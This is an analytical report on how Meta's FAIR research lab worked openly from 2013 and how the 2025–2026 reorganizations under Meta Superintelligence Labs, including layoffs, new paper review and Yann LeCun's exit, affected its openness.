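# Meta's 2025 AI Reorganization and the Openness of Its Research

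## What FAIR was and how openly it worked before 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has run FAIR, a laboratory for basic research in artificial intelligence, since 2013. For most of that time its scientists worked much like university scientists, choosing their own questions and publishing what they found, usually with the code. In 2025 Meta moved FAIR into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and cut its staff. The Information reported a new policy on reviewing FAIR's papers before release, and Fortune (2025) reported that FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, planned to leave. The question is whether FAIR's openness survived these changes, along with its research that helps make AI systems safe.

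### Founding and recruitment

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced FAIR on 9 December 2013. The initials first stood for Facebook AI Research and now stand for Fundamental AI Research. LeCun, the first director, was a professor at New York University (NYU) and a pioneer of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks and underlies most of today's AI.

The laboratory was meant to serve both long-term research and Facebook's products from the start. LeCun wrote that he wanted to bring about major advances in AI over the long term. Lever (2013) reported in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had talked on an earnings call that October about making sense of what people share on Facebook and building services that are more natural to use.

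LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science that when Facebook first approached him, he suggested other people because he would not leave NYU or New York. Zuckerberg let him stay at NYU and in New York, and the laboratory opened an office up the street from the university. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that LeCun's first question about the job was whether Facebook would open-source the work (publish the code for anyone to use and change). Zuckerberg told him not to worry, since the company already did so with its platform software.

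LeCun looked to Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, where he had once worked, as a model for FAIR. He argues in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with a Google executive (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that breakthroughs come when a laboratory hires the best people, gives them the resources they need, points them in a good direction and doesn't interfere.

Facebook offered other professors much the same terms. Under "dual affiliation", a researcher split their time between FAIR and a university, and continued to teach and supervise students. LeCun, writing for Facebook (2018), named colleagues with posts at McGill, Georgia Tech, Montréal, University College London and Tel Aviv, and pointed out that professors of medicine and law often work this way. He also announced millions in funding for the universities FAIR had hired from. In Paris, FAIR had increased the number of its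 doctoral fellows from 15 to 40. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook set up laboratories near universities to suit professors who did not want to move to its California headquarters.

Some critics saw a brain drain from universities. LeCun replied that Facebook took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property, so ideas could pass in both directions, GeekWire reported. Facebook also joined Amazon, Google and Samsung in a program at the University of California, Berkeley, whose partners were expected to publish all the research and release the code openly (Facebook, 2019).

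### What a FAIR researcher could expect

Researchers were largely free to choose what they worked on. One who left in 2021 told Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, that you could pitch a project to your manager and just do it, whether in robotics, computer vision or speech recognition. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, compared it to being a professor with a lot more computing power and money. The company has made the same claim in blog posts, but these two had left and had no need to flatter it.

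Publishing at FAIR was "not just a possibility, it's a requirement", LeCun said in London in late 2016, as Shead reported in *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds*. In its account of FAIR's first five years, Facebook said that its teams published "early and often" and released code, data sets and tools "where possible". TNW's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that FAIR released almost all of its research and most of its code, data and tools. Neither gave a count, and "where possible" leaves room for exceptions, but it is clear enough that FAIR published its work by default.

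FAIR's research often came out fast, because AI researchers had taken to posting preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. In 2014 FAIR posted a paper on memory networks, a way of giving a neural network something like long-term memory. LeCun told TNW that DeepMind, a London laboratory with a very similar idea, posted its own paper three days later to avoid being completely scooped.

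### What "open" can mean

A company can be open in some ways and not others. A published paper gives other scientists the method and the results, and published code lets them run the method themselves. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it processes information. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run and adapt the model, but rebuilding it also takes the training data. A developer also decides how much to disclose about risks, including what it tested for and what went wrong, whether or not it releases the model.

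FAIR's Segment Anything project, from April 2023, was open in most of these senses. Segmenting an image means marking which pixels belong to which object, and each marked area is called a mask. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to produce a mask for whatever a user points to. The team needed far more masks than anyone had collected, so they used the model to help make them. Professional annotators first marked objects with help from an early version of the model, which the team retrained on the annotators' work as they went. In the next stage, the model marked the objects it could detect confidently and the annotators added the ones it had missed. In the final stage, the model worked alone and produced 1.1 billion masks on 11 million licensed photographs.

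Mintun and colleagues described every stage of this in the paper. They released the model under Apache 2.0, a permissive license that allows commercial use, but they released the photographs and masks at reduced resolution and only for certain research uses. They also tested the model on different groups of people, reported that it performed similarly across them, and published standardized fact sheets, called "cards", for both the model and the data. The team set out to study only harms from unfairness and bias.

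Llama 2, the language model Meta released three months later, was open in fewer ways. Goldman reports that anyone could download the weights and source code, but that Meta did not disclose the training data and restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mainly to deter its large competitors.

An earlier Meta language model, OPT-175B, shows how poorly a single scale from closed to open fits these cases. Meta released it in May 2022 with an open code repository, a model card and a data card describing its training data, according to *OPT* (2022), but the license ruled out commercial use. OPT was therefore more useful than Llama 2 to a scientist who wanted to know how the model was made, but less useful to a business that wanted a model to use.

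### Why Meta gave its research away

LeCun usually justified FAIR's openness as a way to recruit scientists. In the London remarks, he said that scientists build careers on the influence of their ideas, so an employer that forbids them to talk about their work "basically" ruins those careers. Shead contrasted FAIR with Apple, which at the time did not let its staff discuss their research and, by some accounts, was falling behind in AI as a result.

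Publication also helped managers judge the research. Basic work may take twenty years to reach a product, if it ever does, and until then a company has little evidence of its value. LeCun tells Manyika that a prize at a major conference, or a couple of hundred citations within months, is a sign that management should pay attention. He has seen ideas rise through industrial laboratories and look amazing because nobody outside had challenged them, so he does not consider unpublished work to be research.

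Facebook also benefited from working openly. LeCun told TNW that being ahead of Google was of little use because a lead never lasted more than a few months, and that the real obstacle was that nobody yet had the science Facebook needed. Facebook could let competitors use its ideas because it made its money by applying them across its own services, which another company would struggle to copy.

PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks, is the best example of openness producing a common standard. A few FAIR researchers started it on top of an older open-source library, and Facebook announced it in early 2017. By the end of 2018, according to Facebook, it was the second-fastest-growing open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and speakers from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla had appeared at its first developer conference. Facebook used PyTorch in its own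 products, so it benefited from outsiders' improvements. Zuckerberg later hoped for something similar from Llama, telling investors in 2024 that open-source AI could become the industry standard, as the Linux operating system had. He argued that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models.

The case for openness rests on self-interest, and it is strongest for research far from anything a company sells. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun places research on a spectrum from basic science to engineering and grants that, at some point toward the engineering end, a company that wants to stay ahead of competitors will not want to publish. In 2013 most of FAIR's work was far from that point, but its work on language models was much closer once chatbots had become a business.

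### Strain before 2025

FAIR lost some of its independence in June 2022, when Meta broke up its central AI organization and moved most of the teams into product groups. FAIR went to Reality Labs, the virtual- and augmented-reality division. Meta (2022) promised that FAIR's "mission and charter will remain unchanged", including its commitment to open science. Many researchers still left, according to Goldman. In the same announcement, Meta moved its Responsible AI team to a different part of the company.

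That November FAIR released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, with open access. It cited papers that did not exist and wrote confidently about the benefits of eating crushed glass. The researchers took it down after three days of criticism, and twelve days later OpenAI released ChatGPT. When FAIR finished the first Llama model, in February 2023, Meta made researchers apply for access. LeCun attributed this restriction to the abuse Galactica had drawn. He has also said, in a *Financial Times* interview that Futurism summarized, that he agreed to build Llama on condition that it be open and free. In this case public anger made Meta more careful, and commercial secrecy played no obvious part.

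Llama had already divided the laboratory. A mostly American team at FAIR built OPT, while a team in Paris was building the smaller Llama, believing that an efficient model could match much larger ones. The Paris team thought it was getting too little computing power. According to McKay's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, which summarizes a September 2023 report by The Information, the dispute went up the chain of command, the head of the Paris office resigned a week before Llama's release, and Meta eventually dropped OPT and put members of both teams on Llama 2. By then more than half of Llama's 14 authors had left the company. The Decoder, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, counted eight departures among OPT's 19 authors.

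Joelle Pineau, the McGill professor who then headed FAIR, admitted to "some tension" and said that leaders from different parts of the business divided up the computing power about once a month. Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* quotes the opening of The Information's report, which is based on people with direct knowledge of the project and describes many of those who quit as embittered. But the dispute was over computing power, and both teams had published their papers. The more lasting pressure probably came from outside FAIR. In early 2023 Zuckerberg set up a separate group, GenAI, to get generative AI into Meta's apps, and The Decoder reports that Meta moved hardware from research to GenAI.

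In January 2024 Zuckerberg brought FAIR and GenAI together. *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (Kahn, 2024) describes the move as a bid to build general-purpose AI faster and to win over researchers who wanted to work on it. Zuckerberg still promised openness, and VentureBeat quoted his plan to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". LeCun, Pineau and the head of GenAI now all reported to the chief product officer. Pineau told Goldman that it made sense for FAIR to be close to the apps, since its research often reached them within months. A former FAIR leader called the change a "blow".

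FAIR also lost responsibility for Llama. Goldman credits FAIR with the first two versions and says a GenAI team then took over, but Kahn credits GenAI with Llama 2. Both may be partly right, because Zuckerberg had drawn on FAIR's staff to form GenAI.

Pineau announced her departure on 1 April 2025. She had directed FAIR since 2023, according to Goldman's Fortune article, *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025). LeCun had given up the directorship in 2018 but stayed on as chief scientist. In the days after Pineau's announcement, Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees. One said that FAIR had been "dying a slow death", and others agreed that exploratory research had been losing priority to products and that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta would not comment on the computing power. Some of the seven were anonymous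 and at least one had left in 2021, so their accounts are better evidence of what FAIR used to be than of its condition that spring. They complained about resources and priorities, and none of those Goldman quotes said that Meta had stopped anyone from publishing.

Not all of them regretted the change. Falcon thought the early years had been a "honeymoon period" and the return to products was natural. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta had laid off in 2022, said it would be great if FAIR disappeared. He argued that companies that want fundamental research should give universities money without conditions and keep their own laboratories close to the product teams.

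LeCun, who was running FAIR again while Meta looked for a successor, denied that the lab was dying. He called it "more like a new beginning" and argued that FAIR could return to the long-term problem of machines that understand the physical world, reason and plan, because GenAI was now handling products. Pineau said support for exploratory research remained strong. Meta said its commitment to FAIR had not changed and that the lab's long-term goals "will ultimately allow us to build our best products".

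## How Meta reorganized its AI research, 2025 to 2026

### A new head for FAIR and a bad launch for Llama 4

Meta hired Pineau in September 2017 to head FAIR's new laboratory in Montreal, and it had no successor ready when she resigned. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta* that she would leave on 30 May and that the company did not directly answer when asked who would take over. On 10 April 2025, Meta was still looking outside the company for a replacement, according to Goldman.

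Meta chose Rob Fergus, who had helped LeCun set up FAIR, to lead the laboratory. Fergus had spent six years at Facebook as a research scientist and then five at Google DeepMind as a research director, according to Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*. Meta must have appointed him between 10 April and the end of May 2025, because Digital Watch described Pineau's 30 May departure as still to come. AIChief's *Meta Recruits Former DeepMind Director Robert Fergus to Head FAIR* (2025) is dated 26 November, which wrongly suggests that Meta brought him in to steady the laboratory after that autumn's layoffs. Fergus accepted the job before Meta Superintelligence Labs existed, and within a few months he was running FAIR on quite different terms.

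Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April, four days after Pineau's announcement. Researchers complained that the release was rushed and lacked transparency, and they suspected Meta of inflating the models' scores. Much of the suspicion came from a ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. Buntz (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers*, reports that an "experimental" version of one Llama 4 model, Maverick, briefly reached second place there. This version gave unusually long answers with emoji and differed from the one the public could download. Meta confirmed that it had entered a variant customized for chat.

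The public versions performed less well. Meta advertised that another of the models, Scout, could take in up to 10 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but developers reported much lower limits in practice. In one run of 20,000 tokens, Scout's output became repetitive junk. Meta's vice president for generative AI denied online speculation that the company had trained the models on test questions. By late October, the Llama 4 models ranked in the 80s and 90s on the Arena's general text leaderboard, behind open models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Llama 4's age explained some of the gap, since it was more than six months old by then, but Meta had not released anything better.

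The GenAI product group, not FAIR, built Llama 4, but that year's results seem to have made Zuckerberg doubt more than that one group. Axios reported in *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) that he was concerned that Meta's existing AI efforts as a whole were not producing the breakthroughs or performance he needed, and that this led to the reorganization and the accompanying hiring. The overhaul therefore included FAIR, although it followed another group's failure.

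### The Scale AI deal and the new division

Zuckerberg began by bringing in new leadership. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, as Entrepreneur reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Scale supplied training data to AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The deal also brought some of Scale's staff to Meta, most importantly Alexandr Wang, the company's 28-year-old founder and chief executive. Goldman (2025), in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, called the plan to put Wang in charge of a new research laboratory a bold bid for relevance against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

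On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, or MSL, in an internal memo. "Superintelligence" has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025), which draws on the memo, reports that the division includes "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and a new laboratory for the next generation of models. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub and an investor in Scale, joined him to run AI products and applied research.

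This was FAIR's third move in about three years, after Reality Labs in 2022 and the product organization in 2024. The earlier moves had put FAIR under executives who focused mainly on headsets or apps. In MSL it answered to someone focused mainly on building the most capable model possible, which is much closer to the work of FAIR's scientists. That could have helped the laboratory or crowded out its research. Goldman noted that Wang was not a computer scientist and that his selection might be unpopular with Meta's AI researchers, many of whom had already left.

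Meta was also hiring scientists from its competitors on terms that universities could not come close to matching. In the memo, Zuckerberg named 11 hires from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Field's article for The Verge, cited reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, a figure that Meta disputed. Some people in the industry told Field they knew of researchers who had turned Meta down because they cared more about working somewhere that shared their values. FAIR had once recruited scientists by promising that they could publish and keep their university posts, whereas the new group offered money, computing power and a chance to work on the largest models.

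In late July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of the new group. Zhao had come from OpenAI in June. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) reports that he had helped create the original ChatGPT and was a key researcher on o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had been the lead scientist "from day one" and that his new title only made this formal.

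LeCun remained chief scientist, but only of FAIR, and a person familiar with the matter told Wagner that he would report to Wang. The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* presented this as new in the August reshuffle, but Wagner had reported it a month earlier. LeCun had already been reporting to the chief product officer, so the change was less of a demotion than it may sound. Zhao's appointment probably mattered more for FAIR, because the scientist with the most say over the division's direction was now a specialist in large language models. LeCun had said publicly that he doubted such models would ever reach human-level intelligence.

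### Four teams and FAIR's new job

Wang reorganized the division again in August. He told staff in a memo that MSL would concentrate on research, products and infrastructure, and he split it into four teams. He dissolved the AGI Foundations group and moved its people into the new teams. There were no layoffs in this round, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to "Accelerate" Push Toward Superintelligence*. The structure below comes from the memo as Field quotes it and the list of leaders in Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*

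| Team | Leaders | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Training and scaling up Meta's largest models, and exploring new kinds of model |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist | Fundamental research, and ideas for TBD Lab to scale up |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Research close to Meta's products, including its assistant, voice and media tools |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel | Computing clusters, data systems and developer tools |

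Wang wrote that FAIR would be "an innovation engine for MSL" and that the aim was to build many of FAIR's ideas and projects into TBD Lab's larger training runs. Training the largest models ties up a huge number of processors, so researchers tend to try a new method on a small model first and use it in a large run only if it looks promising. In Wang's plan, FAIR would do much of this early work, and TBD Lab would scale up what it wanted.

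This differs from the free choice of projects that former FAIR researchers remember. Suppose a researcher has one idea for training language models more cheaply and another for teaching a robot to handle unfamiliar objects. In FAIR's early years, the fate of both ideas would have depended on how interesting they were as research, and scientists elsewhere would have judged the results. Under Wang's plan, the language-model idea might end up in Meta's most important product, while nobody at TBD Lab has an obvious reason to take up the robot idea. Nobody has forbidden the robot project, but a manager deciding who gets processors or a new hire can now defend the language-model project much more easily.

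Wang left some room for other work, writing that "many" of FAIR's projects would be integrated, not all of them. Outlook Business described FAIR as still focused on foundational research, and The Decoder expected it to remain the company's main research hub. The long-term program LeCun had set out that spring was the hardest to fit into Wang's plan, because LeCun wanted to find an alternative to large language models. An idea for replacing those models seems unlikely to be used in a training run for one, unless TBD Lab changed course.

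The plan would also help FAIR by letting it test its ideas in TBD Lab's runs, at a scale it could not reach on its own. Meta had long wanted research to reach its products, but the August plan was new in two ways. Wang named one team, TBD Lab, as the main user of FAIR's work, and he ran that team himself while also managing FAIR's leaders. If the two groups wanted the same processors, Wang had a stake in the decision he would have to make.

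In the passages about FAIR that Field quotes, Wang wrote about where FAIR's ideas should go inside Meta and did not mention publishing papers. The memo is therefore good evidence that FAIR's purpose changed, but weak evidence of any change in its openness.

Around the same time, Meta paused hiring across MSL, except for roles it considered critical to the business. Managers told staff that they needed to plan the 2026 budget after a year of rapid growth, and Wang's staff would review exceptions weekly. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called the freeze and the restructuring "mundane". Wang wrote on X that the company was "only investing more and more" in the division. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to analysts, investors wanted better products that would keep people on Meta's apps and sell more advertising, with superintelligence only as a means to that end.

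The new models were also slow to arrive. Field noted that by the end of August, Meta had reportedly stopped work on Behemoth, which had fallen short of internal expectations, and turned to newer models. TBD Lab had not yet shown results, and it would be some time before anyone could tell whether FAIR's ideas were reaching the lab's models.

### The October cuts

On 22 October 2025, Wang told staff that Meta was cutting roughly 600 of MSL's several thousand positions. Axios broke the story. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, sparing only TBD Lab. Meta confirmed the cuts the same day, according to *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025), an Associated Press story in Virginia Business.

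TBD Lab, which Wang led, kept hiring. It had just recruited Ananya Kumar, a research scientist from OpenAI, and before that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines. Many of Meta's highly paid recent recruits worked there, as Bloomberg noted in *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Meta was moving money and people toward one of its AI research groups, so the cuts do not show that it was losing interest in AI research altogether.

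Wang's stated reason was speed. With a smaller team, he wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would carry more of the load and have more influence. Axios reported that the company had concluded its older AI efforts were too bureaucratic. Zuckerberg had similarly said that summer that it was best to have the smallest group that could "fit the whole thing in their head". SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025) quoted an analyst, Holger Mueller, who thought such changes often happen when new leaders arrive and want to do things differently.

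The argument about speed is stronger for a team training a single very large model than for a laboratory where people pursue separate questions. The team has to agree on data, design and schedule, and every extra person makes that harder. Researchers in the laboratory share fewer decisions, so one person's work on robotics does not slow down another's work on speech unless they need the same equipment.

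According to SiliconANGLE, CNBC quoted an anonymous source at Meta who said that Wang considered the AI unit bloated, with teams such as FAIR and the product groups competing for computing power. MSL had inherited these teams when Zuckerberg created it. Competition for computing power would explain cuts at a basic-research laboratory better than the memo's remarks about conversations, because a smaller FAIR would need fewer processors. However, this explanation relies on an anonymous source, and Wang did not give it as a reason in the passages of the memo that reporters quoted.

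Saving money is a less convincing explanation. Meta expected expenses of about $116 billion in 2025, and SiliconANGLE said the savings would reduce that sum only slightly. Mueller suspected that Meta would quickly spend the saved salaries elsewhere.

Wang encouraged the affected employees to apply for other jobs at Meta and expected most of them to find one, so the number who left the company may be well below 600. This makes little difference to FAIR, which also loses the scientists who move to other teams, such as advertising. Employees had about a month to find a new job at Meta. According to Buntz, Meta cut off their internal access at once and set 21 November as their last day, with 16 weeks' severance pay plus two weeks for each year of service.

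Axios, Buntz and SiliconANGLE did not report how many of the 600 worked at FAIR. Buntz found a notice that Meta had filed with the state of California, which put at least 318 of the layoffs at its Menlo Park headquarters. FAIR's share can't be calculated from that figure, because FAIR also had people in New York, London, Paris, Montreal and several smaller offices, and the product and infrastructure teams had people in Menlo Park too.

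FAIR's losses can be estimated roughly. The *Financial Times*, as Goldman cited it in April, put FAIR at around 1,000 employees. Buntz reported that MSL had just under 3,000 people after the cuts, which means it lost about one job in six. At that rate FAIR would have lost about 170 people, but the true number could be a good deal higher or lower, because TBD Lab lost nobody and FAIR may well have been smaller by October than it was in April. Buntz wrote that Meta was scaling FAIR back "significantly", which is plausible, but he had no figure for the laboratory.

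Some later accounts got the number of FAIR cuts wrong. The Next Web (2026) wrote that Meta "cut 600 FAIR researchers" after LeCun had left. The 600 covered three teams, and many of them were not researchers at FAIR. Meta also announced the cuts on 22 October, almost three weeks before Fortune reported that LeCun was planning to leave. The order matters for explaining his departure, because he was still FAIR's chief scientist when Wang made the cuts.

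After the layoffs, Bloomberg reported in *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025) that on 27 October Meta had moved Vishal Shah, who had run its virtual-reality "metaverse" effort for four years, into MSL to lead AI products under Friedman. In less than seven months, FAIR had changed directors, joined a new division, received a new purpose and lost an unknown share of its staff, and LeCun's exit followed within weeks.

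### The company-wide upheaval of 2026

In 2026 Meta turned to reorganizing the rest of the company around AI. Zuckerberg and his senior executives worked out a plan at a retreat in Hawaii in January, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on internal documents and people familiar with the project. They called it Project OT, for "Organisation Transformation". AI systems would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would supervise the systems. Two of Reuters' sources said executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60 percent. Executives planned two waves of restructuring, in May and November.

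The first went ahead on 20 May, when Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or a tenth of its workforce. Another 7,000 would change roles, according to an NPR report in OPB, *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). Employees had learned on 18 May that Meta would reassign those 7,000 to new AI work, the *New York Times* reported in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta also eliminated about 6,000 open positions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March and called the layoffs the deepest cut since 2022 and 2023. They followed smaller rounds in January and March. The January round took about 1,500 jobs from Reality Labs, the division FAIR had left two years before.

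Zuckerberg cancelled the second wave of layoffs on the night of 19 May, hours before the first began. Reuters reported that employees were in open revolt by then, and that internal data suggested AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were not delivering the productivity gains the plan depended on. In June he ruled out further layoffs in 2026 and admitted mistakes in the overhaul (Gupta, 2026, *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026*).

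Meta's stated aims for the overhaul, in an internal memo that The Next Web quotes, were "engineering productivity and product quality", so the 7,000 reassignments are not evidence that AI research expanded. An engineer who moves to that kind of work adds to the number of AI jobs without joining anything like FAIR. The number of AI jobs at Meta in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how much basic research the company was paying for.

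MSL and TBD Lab both remained in place through the year. In August 2026, MSL hired Luke Metz, a prominent researcher who had returned to OpenAI earlier that year after a period at Thinking Machines (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Tulloch left the following month. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person briefed on the matter, who said Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models. The article describes TBD Lab as the center of Zuckerberg's AI strategy, with Wang still in charge of the lab.

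FAIR's position in 2026 is much less clear. It kept its name and its place as one of MSL's four teams through the reorganization of August 2025, and it was still a separate unit when Meta made the October cuts. Fergus led it in August 2025, but it is not established whether he still did a year later, or how large the laboratory was by then. The figure of 1,000 employees from early 2025 is out of date, because it predates MSL, the October cuts and any changes from the layoffs and reassignments of May 2026.

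The company-wide percentages do not show how many people FAIR lost in May 2026. A tenth of a laboratory with several hundred people would be a few dozen, but executives had considered cutting some teams by 60 percent, so they were not planning to cut every team equally. FAIR could have lost almost nobody or far more than a tenth of its staff.

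## The view that academic openness at Meta has ended

Some of the people who know FAIR best think its academic way of working is over, or nearly so. LeCun has come close to saying this since he left. Several former researchers were saying something like it even before the 2025 reorganization, and a few outside commentators accept at least part of it. Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place, but their remarks add up to roughly this:

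1. Fundamental research needs scientists who can choose their own topics.
2. It also needs scientists who are free to publish, because otherwise nobody outside can check the work or build on it.
3. Inside a company, both freedoms last only as long as senior people protect them.
4. During 2025, Meta restricted both freedoms and lost the people who had protected them.

Anyone who accepts all four can hold this view even though FAIR still exists and still publishes. Papers take months to write and review, so a laboratory can keep publishing old work for some time after it stops taking on new work of the same kind.

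LeCun has long refused to count unpublished work as research, so he would readily agree about publication. The claim about senior protectors is more disputable, though some evidence for it comes from his own career. Heikkilä's *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, a *Financial Times* interview published in January 2026, recounts that LeCun returned to academia after Bell Laboratories lost much of its funding in a corporate shake-up. When Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013, LeCun made it a condition that the new laboratory make its results public. Zuckerberg agreed, but a promise to one recruit is not a company-wide rule, and it is most useful while that recruit is still there to invoke it.

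LeCun gave another example at the VivaTech conference in June 2026. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly. LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued vehemently for release until Zuckerberg agreed and asked them how to do it. Although this is LeCun's own account and concerns a model's weights, not a scientific paper, it is a concrete case of senior people having to argue hard for openness inside Meta and succeeding.

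### What former researchers describe

The former employees who spoke to Goldman in April 2025 were mostly unhappy about the choice of research topics. One, who had left FAIR in 2023 to found a startup, called the lab around 2019 "a very special place" and thought that Zuckerberg now clearly valued the GenAI product group more than FAIR. The researcher who remembered pitching any project he liked said that more and more people were "being forced to move into generative AI".

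These interviews complicate the view that Meta ended FAIR's openness in 2025, because they predate both Meta Superintelligence Labs and the new review of papers. If FAIR was already dying that April, the reorganization sped up a decline that had started years earlier. The researcher who complained about generative AI also blamed the whole industry, and saw the same thing happening at Google and Microsoft. Google had merged its AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, and the combined laboratory concentrated more on Gemini models.

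One former FAIR researcher cited by Goldman did not think the laboratory would disappear. He called the turn to products part of a cycle in which companies exploit what already works but keep a basic-research team to be ready for the next wave. He may well be right about companies' motives, but his view assumes that the team will still have people who know how to do exploratory work when the company wants it again.

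More specific evidence came in January 2026, when LeCun told MIT Technology Review that Meta had eliminated FAIR's robotics group, which he considered a strategic mistake. Closing a group directly limits what scientists can work on. LeCun did not say when or why Meta closed it, but the decision fits Wang's plan for FAIR to supply ideas to TBD Lab, which had little obvious use for robotics.

The evidence on publishing comes mainly from unnamed people. In the autumn of 2025, two told The Information that FAIR's research would have to go through additional review before release, and six said that some of FAIR's members saw this as a new restriction on their freedom. The Information also reported that Meta was pushing FAIR to contribute to products and spend less time sharing research outside the company, since sharing can help competitors. Six is a small number for a laboratory that had around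 1,000 employees that spring, and some of the six may not have worked there. But they were describing a change under way at the time, while most of Goldman's sources were comparing FAIR with how they remembered it.

### How LeCun left

Two of The Information's sources said that the changes bothered LeCun so much that he talked to colleagues in September 2025 about quitting as FAIR's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, which summarizes the same report, says he considered stepping down partly because of Shengjia Zhao's appointment as chief scientist of the superintelligence group. By then, LeCun had also begun reporting to Wang. The review of papers therefore does not fully explain why he considered quitting, and giving up the title would not necessarily have meant leaving Meta.

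By 11 November, LeCun had told colleagues that he planned to leave within months and start a company, and he was in early talks to raise money, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Smith (2025) in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*. He later told Heikkilä that the leak had sped up his plans. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported that he told Meta's staff in a memo on 19 November that he was leaving, and said he would stay until the end of the year.

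LeCun's public announcement was friendly. He wrote that his new company would continue the research he had pursued with colleagues at FAIR and NYU, and that independence was a way to "maximize its broad impact" because many of the research's uses lay outside Meta's commercial interests. Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years* quotes this passage along with his thanks to Zuckerberg, Bosworth and two other executives for supporting FAIR. He called FAIR's impact "spectacular" and its creation his proudest non-technical achievement, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. He did not complain about publication rules in any of the passages these two outlets quoted.

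People who resign tend to be polite about their employers, especially when they hope to do business with them. LeCun was blunter a few weeks later, when he told Heikkilä that staying had become "politically difficult" and that the people Meta had hired for its superintelligence work were "completely LLM-pilled" (LLM stands for large language model). He said Wang learned fast but had no experience of research and did not know what would attract or repel a researcher. When Heikkilä pointed out that he now had a much younger boss, LeCun replied that Wang wasn't telling him what to do either.

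That reply counts against the claim that Meta took away scientists' free choice of topic, at least in LeCun's case. Heikkilä also writes that LeCun's role at the new company would give him the same kind of research freedom he had at Meta. But LeCun was a Turing Award winner who had founded the laboratory, and a junior researcher could not have counted on the same treatment. LeCun suggested this himself when he added that you certainly don't tell "a researcher like me" what to do.

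Other explanations come from anonymous sources. Bloomberg reported, according to Engadget, that LeCun had trouble getting resources for his projects as Meta concentrated on competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Decoder also cited politics, since LeCun criticized the Trump administration while Zuckerberg supported parts of its economic policy. The resource explanation is plausible because former employees had said in April that FAIR got less computing power than the product teams. Such a shortage would also limit researchers' free choice of topic, because they could be allowed to pursue an idea but lack the processors to test it.

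### Language models or openness?

Much of what LeCun said in public was about language models. He thinks they are useful but will never reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and cannot predict the results of actions in the physical world. He proposes instead "world models", which learn how things behave from video and other sensor data.

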